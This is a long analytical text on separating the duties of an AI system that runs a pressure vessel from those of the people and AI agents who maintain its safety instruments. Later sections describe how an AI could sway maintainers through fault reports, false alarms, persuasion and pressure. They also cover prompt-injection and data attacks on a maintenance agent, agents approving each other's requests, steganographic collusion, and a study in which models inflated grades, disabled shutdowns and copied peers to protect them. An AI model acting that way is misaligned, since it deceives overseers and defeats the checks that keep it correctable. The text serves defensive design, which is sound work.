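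More recent access systems have the same difficulty. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) prove that the safety problem for "next-generation access control", which assigns permissions through attributes of users and resources, is coNP-complete under mild assumptions. Their algorithm is much faster than brute force under realistic conditions, but it comes close to its worst case on real examples of mutually exclusive attributes.

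For most plants, the more useful lesson is that excluding one role from another does not guarantee separation of duties. If a "shift engineer" role gives permission both to adjust and to test, excluding "adjuster" from "tester" does not stop a shift engineer from doing both. Exclusions that were sufficient when written may become insufficient when one role's permissions change.

The model also treats permissions as unrelated. In practice, someone who can edit the access list can obtain every other permission, so a program that counts this as one permission among many will miss the person in the company who could do the most harm. Such a program also counts accounts rather than people, so it would treat one technician with two accounts as two users.

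### Smokestack monitors

US power plants measure their own emissions with monitors in the smokestack. Under the emission trading programmes, a plant that reports more pollution needs more allowances, so it gains from low readings, much as the AI system does. The federal rule for these monitors, 40 CFR Part 75, leaves their daily operation to the plant but assigns an important check to a testing body. EPA's *Air Emissions Testing Body (AETB)* explains that this body must perform all *relative accuracy test audits* and meet standards of competence, including experience and knowledge of the test methods. In an audit, testers measure the stack gas with their own equipment and compare the result with the monitor's reading.

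The testing standard from ASTM, a standards organisation, clearly divides duties by excluding daily operation and maintenance of the monitors from its definition of testing. But it defines a testing body only as "a company or other entity" that performs such tests. That wording alone would not exclude a department of the power company, and an outside firm may still depend on the plant for its fees.

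Part 75 also limits the plant's freedom over settings. J. J. Keller's *Appendix A to Part 75* (2023), which reprints the technical requirements, covers the *span* of a sulphur dioxide monitor. The span determines the gas concentrations the plant uses for calibration. The plant estimates the highest concentration it could emit and sets the span at 1 to 1.25 times that value, rounded up. A higher span needs approval from the EPA's Administrator. If a monitor fails its accuracy test because of where its probe is, the plant must move the probe. This requirement partly addresses the problem with the vessel's temperature probe, although a plant could still change the flow after the testers leave.

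The plant must also write down how it will adjust each component, initially and after repairs, according to J. J. Keller's reprint of Appendix B. An auditor who suspects tampering can then compare what the plant did with the written procedure.

Calibration also depends on an accurate reference. Part 75 monitors are calibrated against bottled gas whose concentration must be within 2% of the value on its label. EPA's *Protocol Gas Verification Program and Minimum Competency Requirements for Air Emission Testing* (2011) reports three audits in which testers analysed a small blind sample of bottles from each supplier.

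| Audit | Gas components outside the 2% limit | Production sites with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, 2003 | 11% | 57% |
| EPA Inspector General, 2009 | 11% | 39% |
| EPA, 2010 | 10% | 40% |

If a reference bottle is wrong, even an honest technician will make the monitor wrong by adjusting it to match. Similarly, if the contractor's reference gauge read 2% low, calibrating against it would make the vessel's shutdown come at about 10.2 bar instead of 10.

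EPA responded by adding another independent party. Every year, NIST analyses a few bottles from each production site that sells this gas for Part 75 monitors. At four bottles per site, EPA estimated the annual cost at about $7,200 per site, which would add only about $2 to the price of a bottle that cost between $225 and $665. The chain of checks has to end somewhere, and here it ends with NIST, a national measurement laboratory that doesn't run a power plant or sell the gas.

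### Required inspections on aircraft

US airline rules divide the work between mechanics and inspectors. eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, the government's online text of these rules, requires each airline to list the work that requires inspection. The list must include any work that could endanger the aircraft if done badly or with the wrong parts. Nobody may perform a required inspection of their own work.

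That ban is separation per job, since it applies to each item of work. The rules also require airlines to organise inspection separately from other maintenance, which is a form of fixed separation. An inspector must have suitable training and qualifications, and must work under an inspection unit's control during the inspection.

A maintenance manager who wants the aircraft back in service also can't overrule the inspector's rejection. Only the inspection unit's supervisors, or a manager with overall responsibility for both inspection and maintenance, can do that. So the separation ends near the top of the airline, where one person is still responsible for both safety and keeping aircraft in service. A similar arrangement at the vessel would let the engineer's manager, but not the production manager, overrule a failed test.

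A further rule applies to long flights by twin-engine aircraft, where losing both engines would be disastrous. An airline must normally avoid working on the same critical system for both engines in one maintenance visit if a mistake could make that system fail. If it can't, it must use different technicians, or have a second qualified person directly supervise the one who does both, and then verify the work with a ground test. Forbidding self-inspection wouldn't be enough, because a technician who misunderstands a part will probably install it wrongly both times.

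### What changed when China automated its air monitors

These rules show that separation is workable, but not how much it changes the readings. The best evidence on this comes from China, where local officials had a stake in the pollution figures their own cities reported. The central government then introduced automatic monitoring, which gave local officials much less opportunity to alter the numbers. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares reported pollution before and after the change.

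They used 654 *regression discontinuity designs*, each comparing readings from shortly before and shortly after the day monitoring became automatic. There is no reason for factories, traffic or weather to change permanently on that day, so a sudden jump in the reported figure should come from the change in monitoring. Cities switched on different days, so a single national event is unlikely to have caused all the jumps.

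Reported concentrations of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) rose by 35% immediately after automation and stayed higher. A summary by the American Economic Association gives the increase as 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre, or roughly 30% of the average after automation. Estimates showed an increase in more than 70% of cities, but the increase was statistically significant in only 33 cities. The evidence is therefore much stronger for an average increase than for an increase in any particular city.

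Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased, which suggests people had bought too little protection because they trusted the earlier figures.

It is less certain how much of the 35% was deliberate. Automation changed the equipment and the method of measurement as well as who controlled them, and readings would also have jumped if the old method had been unintentionally biased low. In the working-paper version, Greenstone and colleagues report more underreporting in cities that were poorer or more polluted. The result for more polluted cities fits falsification, since they had more to hide, but poorer cities may have had worse equipment.

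The jump also does not show that the new readings are accurate. Automation made it harder to falsify a number after measuring it, but a city could still clean the air around the monitor. Even so, the 35% change is much larger than the 1.6% gap that Zou found between monitored and unmonitored days in the United States. The comparison is rough because the two studies measure different things in different countries, but it suggests that control of the instruments deserves attention before subtler kinds of influence.

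### The padlock at Buncefield

On 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. The vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), the official account by British safety and environmental regulators, traces the accident to two instruments that failed that night.

The control room's petrol-level gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. while the tank was still filling. An independent high-level switch should have closed the pipeline valves without relying on the gauge or the staff, but it did nothing, and petrol began to spill at 5:37.

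The switch had a test lever. In normal use the lever was horizontal, and a rising tank lid would lift a weight and trigger the shutdown. To test the switch, a technician raised the lever, which imitated a full tank and set off the alarm. The technician was then supposed to return the lever to horizontal and padlock it. Because the same model could also detect low levels, the lever could drop below horizontal, and that position disabled a high-level switch.

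Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch, didn't fit the padlock. Its staff apparently thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, and the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not explained that it held the lever in place. After periodic tests, technicians left the lever either in the disabled position or free to fall into it. The alarm could therefore work during a test even though the switch was useless afterward. According to a bulletin from IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, operating staff doubted the switch even though maintenance tests had found that it worked.

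Nobody needed to falsify anything for this to happen. The same mistake would matter at the pressure vessel, because the 0.4% figure assumes that the transmitter works after each test. If the technicians forget to reopen the valve after one test in 100, each lapse disables the transmitter for a year, which adds one percentage point to the average. One lapse in 250 tests would double the 0.4%. More frequent testing wouldn't reduce this contribution, because each test is another chance to leave the valve shut.

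The gauge had stuck 14 times between the end of August and the accident. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. At other times they called Motherwell, which never properly identified the cause. They didn't enter these faults in the defect log, so the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge failed. Control-room staff could also change any of the gauge's settings, including its alarm levels, although the regulators found no sign that this contributed to the accident.

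Outside auditors had also examined the site. A 2004 audit recommended that the people who managed contractors have competence suited to the risk, but the company seems to have done little about it. The regulators concluded that the audits checked whether a management system existed, not whether anyone used it or whether it worked.

A second technician might not have helped, because someone with the same training would probably have misunderstood the padlock too. It is safer to check the result than to check that a colleague followed the steps. At the vessel, B could watch the transmitter as the pressure first rises after the calibration and compare its reading with a separate gauge. If the valve is still closed, the transmitter won't respond. The equivalent check at Buncefield would have been to lift the switch's weight with the lever where the technicians had left it.

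After the accident, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below horizontal, so the switch no longer depends on a technician knowing what the padlock is for.

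## How an AI system can influence its maintainers

The pin on the Buncefield switch removed one dangerous position, but technicians must still be able to change an instrument's other settings to calibrate it. An acting AI system with no access to the pressure transmitter can therefore change it by getting a technician to do so. The path rule forbids this indirect route too, but closing it completely would mean that no message or reading from the vessel reached the people who maintain its instruments.

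This influence can arise without any plan, as can hazards timed for when a transmitter can't detect them. Training that rewards output will favour any wording of fault reports that tends to result in a higher shutdown pressure for the vessel.

### Reports, data, schedules and attention

The AI system runs the vessel all day and may be the first to notice a fault, so the company will want it to send *fault reports*. Suppose it reports that the vessel shut down early and that the shutdown transmitter probably reads 0.5 bar high. If the transmitter is accurate, a technician who believes the report and lowers the zero point by 0.5 bar raises the shutdown pressure from 10 bar to 10.5. *Work orders* give the system more influence because they specify the repair as well as the fault. If the system ordered a replacement transmitter with heavier smoothing, an ordinary repair would delay the shutdown.

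Technicians also rely on *operating data*. To decide whether the shutdown transmitter needs attention, they may compare its readings over the past month with those of the transmitter that the AI system uses to run the vessel. The system can influence that comparison even if every reading in the log is genuine. For example, if the shutdown transmitter sticks only at pressures above 9 bar, and the system keeps the vessel at 6 bar all month, the two instruments will agree and the comparison will not reveal the fault.

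An AI system that can edit the maintenance calendar can postpone a test. Even without that access, it can influence schedules and budgets. If it lets stocks of the product run low just before a test, stopping production for a day becomes expensive, which gives the production manager a reason to ask for a delay. If it prepares the maintenance forecast, it can make removing the second technician look like an easy way to save money.

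*False alarms* wear down attention. The transmitter in the example develops a hidden failure about once in 125 years. If the AI system reports a suspected failure every week, only about one report in 6,500 will coincide with a new failure. A technician who has found nothing wrong on 50 visits will reasonably take longer to respond to the 51st report, or ignore it. An AI system could cause this innocently, for instance if its training penalized missed faults much more heavily than false reports. An automated maintainer would not get tired, but it might be open to other kinds of influence.

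An AI system can influence a maintainer through *persuasion*, which changes what the maintainer believes, or *pressure*, which changes what the maintainer stands to lose. An AI system that rates contractors or approves their invoices can cause a contractor who refuses its request to lose work or income, without making a threat. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent in one of its tests had pressed a real software maintainer to accept harmful code, and that the maintainer refused.

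*Dependence* on the AI system's advice can build up without any pressure. A technician who asks the system for diagnoses and finds them right 50 times may stop checking. The technician still makes each adjustment, but the system now effectively chooses it, and the technician gets less practice at diagnosing faults alone. A long run of good advice is also weak evidence that the system will give good advice when bad advice would increase output.

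### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The contractor's fee is another source of influence, and a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter. Under a scheme that began in 1996, highly polluting plants had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions from a firm they chose and paid. The rules seemed strict, since the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

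Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator for two years to test a different arrangement. Plants were paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the measurements for a typical textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements. The study covered 473 plants, and the researchers randomly chose about half for a package of changes:

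- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants themselves repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning the plant. Half of these back-checks took place within ten days of the audit visit.
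- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants that had kept the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did.

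| Measure | Plant chooses and pays | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings that auditors placed just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that back-checks found in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the reformed one. This suggests that the improvement did not come from selecting more honest firms, and that vetting the vessel's contractor for good character would not be enough if the contractor's income still depended on pleasing the plant.

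Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the reformed system, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, if plants could still choose their auditor, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy payments, since reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when they began, but that comparison was not randomised. Auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could clean up for the day.

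Gujarat later changed its scheme in response to the findings, according to Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). India's national audit rules of 2025 adopt part of the design, including random assignment and a ban on auditors with financial or family ties to a project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. However, Mongabay India notes that the rules leave payment to later government guidelines and that companies can hire auditors for their own compliance checks. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* identifies another weakness. When a government officer's report conflicts with the auditor's, the officer's report prevails, though only with written reasons and senior approval. A polluter would then most want to influence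 the officer.

### Persuasion by text

An AI system that controls no money can still write to a maintainer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI system.

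The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters received another eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI system and saw what it would have written in their place, but this did not significantly improve their results.

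The advantage also held when real money was involved. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity, and professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, while an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity.

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. They averaged 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinion moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate. A fault report can similarly contain dozens of technical claims that a busy technician has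 no time to check.

In one experiment relevant to how a company should restrict messages, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some AI systems to about the length and speed of the debaters' messages, roughly 50 words every 92 seconds. These systems were no more persuasive than the coached debaters, who moved opinion by 9.7 points, compared with nearly 14 for the unrestricted AI systems. The limits therefore removed only about 30% of the effect and left an AI system as persuasive as a very good human debater.

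It's unclear how well these results carry over to maintenance. The participants were paid volunteers with no professional duty to get the answer right, whereas a technician can test a claim about a transmitter with a gauge. The AI advantage was also smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points versus 7.0). But a maintainer may work with the same AI system for years, and the participants had only short conversations with theirs.

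Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is less reassuring for an instrument than for an election, because a technician can lower a zero point in a few minutes, and the change stays until the next test. A waiting period between a request and an adjustment might help, but the study took no measurements between the end of the conversation and the follow-up.

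### Maintainers in the world model

A safety proof for the vessel has to include the maintainers, because their actions determine Θ. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest describing each person by a set of possible behaviours, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the verifier to prove that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set.

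Let B be the set of behaviours open to a single maintainer, and let m_b be the world model in which the maintainer follows behaviour b. The verifier must show that ψ(π, m_b) is acceptable for every b in B, so it doesn't need to predict what the maintainer will do. If B includes arriving late, skipping a visit or misreading a gauge, the proof must hold in all of those cases.

But the engineer must decide whether B includes disconnecting the transmitter and wiring in a steady signal of 8 bar. If it does, that behaviour prevents the shutdown, so the proof fails for any AI system that might overheat the vessel. If it doesn't, the proof can succeed, but only because the engineer has assumed that the maintainer is honest. The AI system may be able to make that assumption false. Replacing the assumption with a probability, such as one dishonest maintainer in 1,000, doesn't solve the problem if the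 figure comes from workplaces where no AI system was trying to influence anyone.

A bound on the *number* of compromised maintainers is more useful. Suppose there are three maintainers, at most one is compromised, and a change to the settings takes effect only if two of them approve it. The compromised maintainer may do anything, but the other two approve a change only if their own measurements support it. A harmful change would therefore need approval from at least one uncompromised maintainer, whose measurements would have to support it. This is impossible if those measurements are sound, so we can again prove that no harmful change takes effect, without predicting what the compromised maintainer does.

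With three maintainers, one of them compromised, the rule must require exactly two approvals. If one were enough, the compromised maintainer could act alone, and if all three were required, that person could block every repair. More generally, suppose there are n maintainers, at most f of them compromised, and k approvals are required. The compromised maintainers can't approve a change by themselves if k > f, and they can't block a repair if k ≤ n − f. Both conditions can hold only if n is at least 2f + 1.

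The proof is only as good as the evidence for "at most one of three", which has to cover several things:

- Nobody can get round the approvals. A technician who can open the housing alone doesn't need a second signature, so the housing needs a lock that takes two maintainers' keys.
- "Compromised" includes "deceived". A technician who sincerely believes a false report can do the same damage as one who has taken a bribe.
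- No single influence reaches two of them. A misleading message to all three, a shared reference gauge or a common employer could each compromise more than one person at a time.
- The bound holds for as long as the vessel runs. If each maintainer has an independent 1% chance of becoming compromised in a year, the chance that at least two do is about 0.03%. After ten years with the same three people, it is about 2.6%.

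An influence that affects every maintainer can easily outweigh the benefit of having several. If there were also a 0.5% chance each year of an event that compromised all three maintainers, such as a false service bulletin, the yearly figure would rise from 0.03% to about 0.53%, which is more than the transmitter's own 0.4%.

The Gujarat figures allow a rough comparison between improving maintainers' incentives and adding more maintainers. If each of three maintainers acted wrongly on 29% of jobs, independently of the others, at least two would do so on about 20% of jobs. If each acted wrongly on 5%, that share would fall to about 0.7%. A single maintainer with good incentives, at 5%, would therefore do better than three with bad ones, at 20%. The comparison is rough because falsifying a pollution reading is different from sabotaging a transmitter. The 20% is also probably too low, because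 people paid by the same source are unlikely to act wrongly independently of each other.

### Two hundred requests

Suppose each request from the AI system has a 1% chance of leading a maintainer to make a harmful change. If the system makes 200 requests and they are independent, the chance that at least one leads to a harmful change is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

| Requests per year | Chance of at least one success |
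|---|---|
| 4 | 4% |
| 12 | 11% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 200 | 87% |

Limiting the number of requests helps, but it isn't enough. If each request has a 1% chance of causing a harmful change, 12 requests a year give an 11% chance of at least one. Reducing that to below 0.4% would require each request to have less than about a one in 3,000 chance of success, so the company also has to make individual requests less dangerous. The limit should cover the whole company as well as each vessel. A thousand vessels with 12 requests each would send 12,000 a year, and at 1% about 120 of them would succeed.

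The 1% could be the chance that technicians forget to reopen the transmitter's valve after a visit, which would involve no deception. The next visit would normally correct that mistake, so the system gains mainly if it can tell when to stop requesting visits.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose one maintainer in 100 agrees to every request and the others never agree. If all 200 requests go to one randomly chosen maintainer, the chance of success is only 1%. If each request goes to a newly drawn maintainer from a large pool, the chance is 87% again. A refused request that is made again should therefore go to the person who refused it.

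Real maintainers probably fall somewhere between these cases. An AI system that learns from refused requests could also do better than the table shows, because its later requests would be more likely to succeed than its early ones. The company can make this learning harder by only acknowledging each request, without giving reasons or telling the system what the technician did.

### Matching countermeasures to channels

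No single countermeasure works against every kind of influence. The ratings below are judgements about the vessel and not experimental results.

| Channel | Fixed-form messages | Request limit | Random assignment | Separate funding | Evidence gathered alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault reports and work orders | Partial | Partial | Weak | None | Strong |
| Operating data | None | None | None | None | Strong |
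| Schedules and budgets | None | Weak | None | Strong for budgets only | None |
| False alarms | Weak | Strong | Weak | None | Partial |
| Persuasion | Strong | Partial | Weak | None | Partial |
| Pressure | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong if financial | Weak |
| Dependence on advice | Strong | Weak | None | None | Strong |

With a *fixed-form message*, the AI system can only choose from a short list. Six fault codes and an "urgent" box allow only 12 possible messages, so an engineer can decide in advance how maintainers respond to each one. No response has to change the settings, since "test the transmitter within a week" is enough. The verifier can then check all 12 responses, which would be impossible with free text. The form is far more restrictive than the word limit that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, so it probably reduces persuasion by much more than 30%, but they did not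 test a fixed form. The system can still send a false message. The form should not include a field for the size of the error, because a technician might simply enter that number as the correction.

A request limit is the most direct way to deal with false alarms, but it could also block a genuine warning. Reports above the limit could go to the safety manager, who can stop the vessel but has no key to the transmitter. The AI system could then interrupt production by reporting too often, but it could not get the settings changed that way.

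Random assignment stops the AI system, or the plant's managers, from choosing a lenient technician. It does little against a message that works on almost anyone. In the persuasion experiments, the AI advantage was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, so there may be no obvious group of resistant people to choose from. Each assignment should last for a whole job or a whole year, because drawing a new technician after each refusal would help the system find someone who agrees.

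Separate funding would mean that the contractor's fee is fixed in advance and comes from a budget that neither the AI system nor the production manager controls. This funding should also cover back-checks, in which a second firm repeats some calibrations without warning. If the firm repeats one in five, a technician who falsifies five calibrations has a 67% chance of having at least one of them repeated.

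Having the maintainer gather evidence alone is the only one of these measures that deals with misleading operating data. The AI system has no part in a calibration done with a hand pump and an outside gauge. Persuasion also matters less, because the technician doesn't have to decide whether to believe the report. However, every check stops the vessel, and the result still depends on the gauge.

None of these measures prevents the test from being postponed. Separate funding pays for the visit, but a production manager under pressure can still ask to postpone it until next month. The shutdown system could stop the vessel automatically once a test is two weeks overdue, so an AI system that caused a longer delay would lose output.

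## When the maintainer is also an AI system

Much of a maintenance contractor's work isn't physical. A language model with access to the plant's records can notice that a transmitter looks suspect, find the right procedure, choose a spare part and book a technician. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) claims that such agents are already in common production use. It gives no figures for this, but the appeal is clear. The paper prices half an hour of a human planner's time at $45, while the model it tested took about 23 seconds per decision. If the safety instrument is a log or a test grader, an AI maintainer can do the whole job, because repairing the instrument means editing code.

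The access ban still applies, but it is less clear what counts as a separate maintainer. A company could run the vessel with one copy of a model and maintain it with another copy that has its own account and instructions. An access list would show two parties, but they would have the same knowledge and blind spots. The acting system could also use itself as a stand-in for the maintainer, privately testing fault reports until it found one likely to get the zero point lowered. A limit on requests to the maintainer wouldn't count those attempts.

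### Repairs withheld and repairs wasted

ConfGuard is a pair of checks around a language-model agent that decides when machines need maintenance. The agent receives an estimate of how many more operating cycles a machine will last, and chooses among immediate maintenance, an inspection and no action. It can fail to order a repair that a failing machine needs, or order one for a healthy machine. Arunkumar and colleagues price the first error at $50,000 and the second at $200, so a repair is worth ordering whenever it has more than a one in 250 chance of preventing a failure. For a shutdown transmitter, a needless repair can cost far more than $200 if the technician leaves a valve shut.

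Attackers could plant false instructions in the manuals that the maintenance agent reads, or slightly alter the sensor data. An acting AI system can influence both the text the agent reads and the sensor data through its permitted work, since it writes fault reports and controls the pressure that the transmitter measures.

The first check relies on the fact that, between repairs, a machine's remaining life can't rise and can't fall by more than one cycle per cycle of use. If a machine had 80 cycles left ten cycles ago, it should have at least 70 now. The check compares each new estimate with the recent ones it has accepted, and passes the case to a person if the new estimate breaks this rule by more than a set margin.

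The second check applies a fixed rule to the range of plausible remaining life. If the whole range is below 25 cycles, the machine needs maintenance now. If the whole range is above 60, it needs nothing. Otherwise it needs an inspection. If the agent decides differently, the check rejects the decision and allows one more try before calling a person. In one example, the range is about 42 to 98 cycles, and a fake service bulletin persuades the agent to order an immediate replacement. The agent truthfully reports 70 cycles, so a check on that number alone would pass the order, but the second check rejects it because the rule requires an inspection.

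Arunkumar and colleagues tested this on simulated jet engines. The weaker safeguard in the table is a fixed range check in the first two rows and a cautious prompt in the last two.

| Attack | Success against the weaker safeguard | Success against ConfGuard |
|---|---|---|
| One undetected change to the data makes a healthy engine look worn out | 52.9% | 4.6% |
| One undetected change makes a failing engine look healthy | 15.1% | 0% |
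| False instructions in a manual change how urgent the agent thinks the work is | 29% | 0% |
| A standard disturbance of the sensor data leads to a harmful decision | 54% | 12% |

The drawback is that the first check sent 2.7% of undisturbed cases to a person. Arunkumar and colleagues acknowledge that the 0% success rate for false instructions is less impressive than it looks, because they count an attack as successful only if the decision departs from the fixed rule, and the check rejects exactly those decisions. False instructions that changed something else, such as the part number, still worked 16% of the time, compared with 18% under the cautious prompt.

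Under the sensor attacks, harmful decisions rose from 54% to 88% when only the second check was in place. Without the check, the agent had sometimes hedged by ordering an inspection, which happened to be safe. The check applied its rule to the same corrupted data and rejected the inspection, and the agent then made the harmful choice. A second party that depends on the first party's data can therefore be worse than having none.

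An attacker who changed the data a little at each step did much better than the table suggests and could cause a false alarm in 63.8% of healthy cases. This worked because every accepted estimate became part of the history for judging the next one. An acting AI system that runs a vessel all year has plenty of time for such small changes. Updating the history only at human-verified inspections every 25 cycles cut the false alarm rate to 48.0%, but inspections every 50 cycles brought no benefit, with a rate of 65.5%.

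### Two agents with half a job each

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes software from Amazon for running many agents together. Separation of duties is one of the software's design rules, and the way it handles new programs shows how two agents can split a job.

One agent writes and compiles a program but can't run it. A second agent can run the compiled program but can't change it. The parent agent that started both hands the program over by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. If a malicious instruction takes over the writer, its program still won't run without the hand-over, and if one takes over the runner, it can't alter the program. At the vessel, one AI maintainer could write new calibration settings and another could load them after the plant's engineer had approved the hash. The engineer would still have to judge whether the settings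 were right.

L3M enforces some rules on every agent. For example, no agent can grant itself permissions. But the split between writer and runner is a pattern that users may ignore.

Another optional pattern lets an agent use a text without reading it. A fresh agent with no permissions reads the text and answers one question with "yes", "no" or "unclear", and the first agent receives only that word. The answer carries at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6, provided that nothing else about the exchange, such as its timing, carries information. The acting AI system could then write fault reports in free text, and the maintainer would learn only whether a report gave grounds for a test. The fresh agent could still be fooled, and a wrong "no" would leave a failed transmitter in place.

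L3M also uses a second model, which has no tools, to review any irreversible action an agent proposes if no permission has already limited its reach. The two models can exchange arguments for a round or so, and the software refers the action to a person only if they still disagree. This saves a lot of human attention, but the person never sees an action that both models wrongly judge safe. By default the reviewer is a smaller model, or the agent's own model if the user hasn't set up a smaller one. Eisenach and colleagues call review an extra layer of defence and rely on permissions for the real boundary, which seems right.

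### Approving each other's requests

In the study of the four-role system, Jing quotes an industry analysis on a weakness of separating duties among AI agents. People can't approve their own requests, but "agents can, by routing through each other."

Suppose maintainers A and B must approve each other's adjustments. If each has learned that its own requests go through more smoothly when it approves the other's, both will approve everything. Alternatively, A can ask B to submit a request on A's behalf, and then approve it. In both cases, the recorded requester and approver differ on every job, so the rule against forbidden combinations is satisfied even though nobody has checked the requests.

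A company can prevent agents from exchanging favours by making approval run one way, so that if agent B approves agent A's work, A never approves B's. It should ban longer loops, in which B approves A's work, C approves B's and A approves C's, because they have the same weakness. Without loops, the chain of approvals has to end with an approver whose work no other agent approves, and that role should probably go to a person or a fixed rule. The company should also treat an agent and every agent it has started as one party, since an agent's approval means little when it comes from one that it started itself.

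### Coordination with and without messages

Agents can also coordinate deliberately. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, treats collusion as one of three basic ways groups of AI systems fail, along with miscoordination and conflict. In the simplest case, the agents message each other. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI test had exchanged messages on a message board that nobody had approved.

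Agents whose messages are monitored may have a reason to hide them. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) sets out when doing so benefits them. It divides an agent's training objective into a main goal and a set of conditions on how the agent may reach it. Suppose two maintainers score 10 for doing all their tests, and 13 if they skip some and cover for each other. If a supervisor who notices deducts 8, colluding openly leaves them with 5, while colluding secretly leaves them with 13. Training that rewards the score would therefore favour secret collusion, even if neither agent intends to deceive.

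The usual technique is *steganography*, which means hiding one message inside another. Calibration records have plenty of room for this. If the last digit of a pressure reading is too fine to matter, the last digits of four readings can carry any of 10,000 messages. Software could round the readings, but free text is harder to clean. Motwani and colleagues considered having another model paraphrase all messages and found this insufficient, because a paraphrase keeps the meaning, and an agent can hide a signal in its choice of what to say. The models they tested had limited steganographic ability, though GPT-4 was markedly better than the rest. Those measurements are too old to give reassurance about current models, but the argument about incentives has held up better.

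Motwani and colleagues mention *focal points*, choices that stand out so clearly that separate parties settle on them without communicating. Two copies of one model can coordinate even more easily. If each has to decide whether to report a skipped test, each can predict the other's decision from its own inclination, and a monitor will find no communication between them.

When two AI maintainers coordinate to hide a skipped test, it can look exactly like two agents making the same mistake. A coordinating agent would have reported the skipped test if it had expected the other to refuse to go along, while a mistaken agent would have behaved the same way regardless. An engineer could test for coordination by telling one maintainer that the other has already filed a report, though a capable agent might suspect a trick.

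### Models that protect other models

The most relevant recent evidence is *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study led by Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley. It tested whether each of eight leading models would, without being asked, protect another model from shutdown. According to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), which covers the first seven models, a model at a fictional company had to grade another model's work or manage the files that contained that model, and doing the task faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown.

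All the models protected their peers to some degree, by inflating grades, editing shutdown settings, or copying the other model to a different server. When Gemini 3 Flash had a good history with a peer, it disabled that peer's shutdown in 99.7% of trials. The models also protected peers they had worked badly with, though less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused the task openly and argued for an appeals process, which a supervisor can handle far more easily than a false grade.

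Google DeepMind had reported shortly before that earlier findings of models resisting their own shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Song told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such emphasis, so that explanation probably doesn't apply here. The reason for the behaviour is still unknown. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) notes that the study defines peer-preservation by its outcome and makes no claim about genuine social motives. A replication with five of the models confirmed the direction of the effect but not always its size. The four models it tested with human colleagues protected them from dismissal about as much as they protected other models. A general reluctance to cause harm is therefore a more likely explanation than loyalty among AI systems, though the grade is false in either case.

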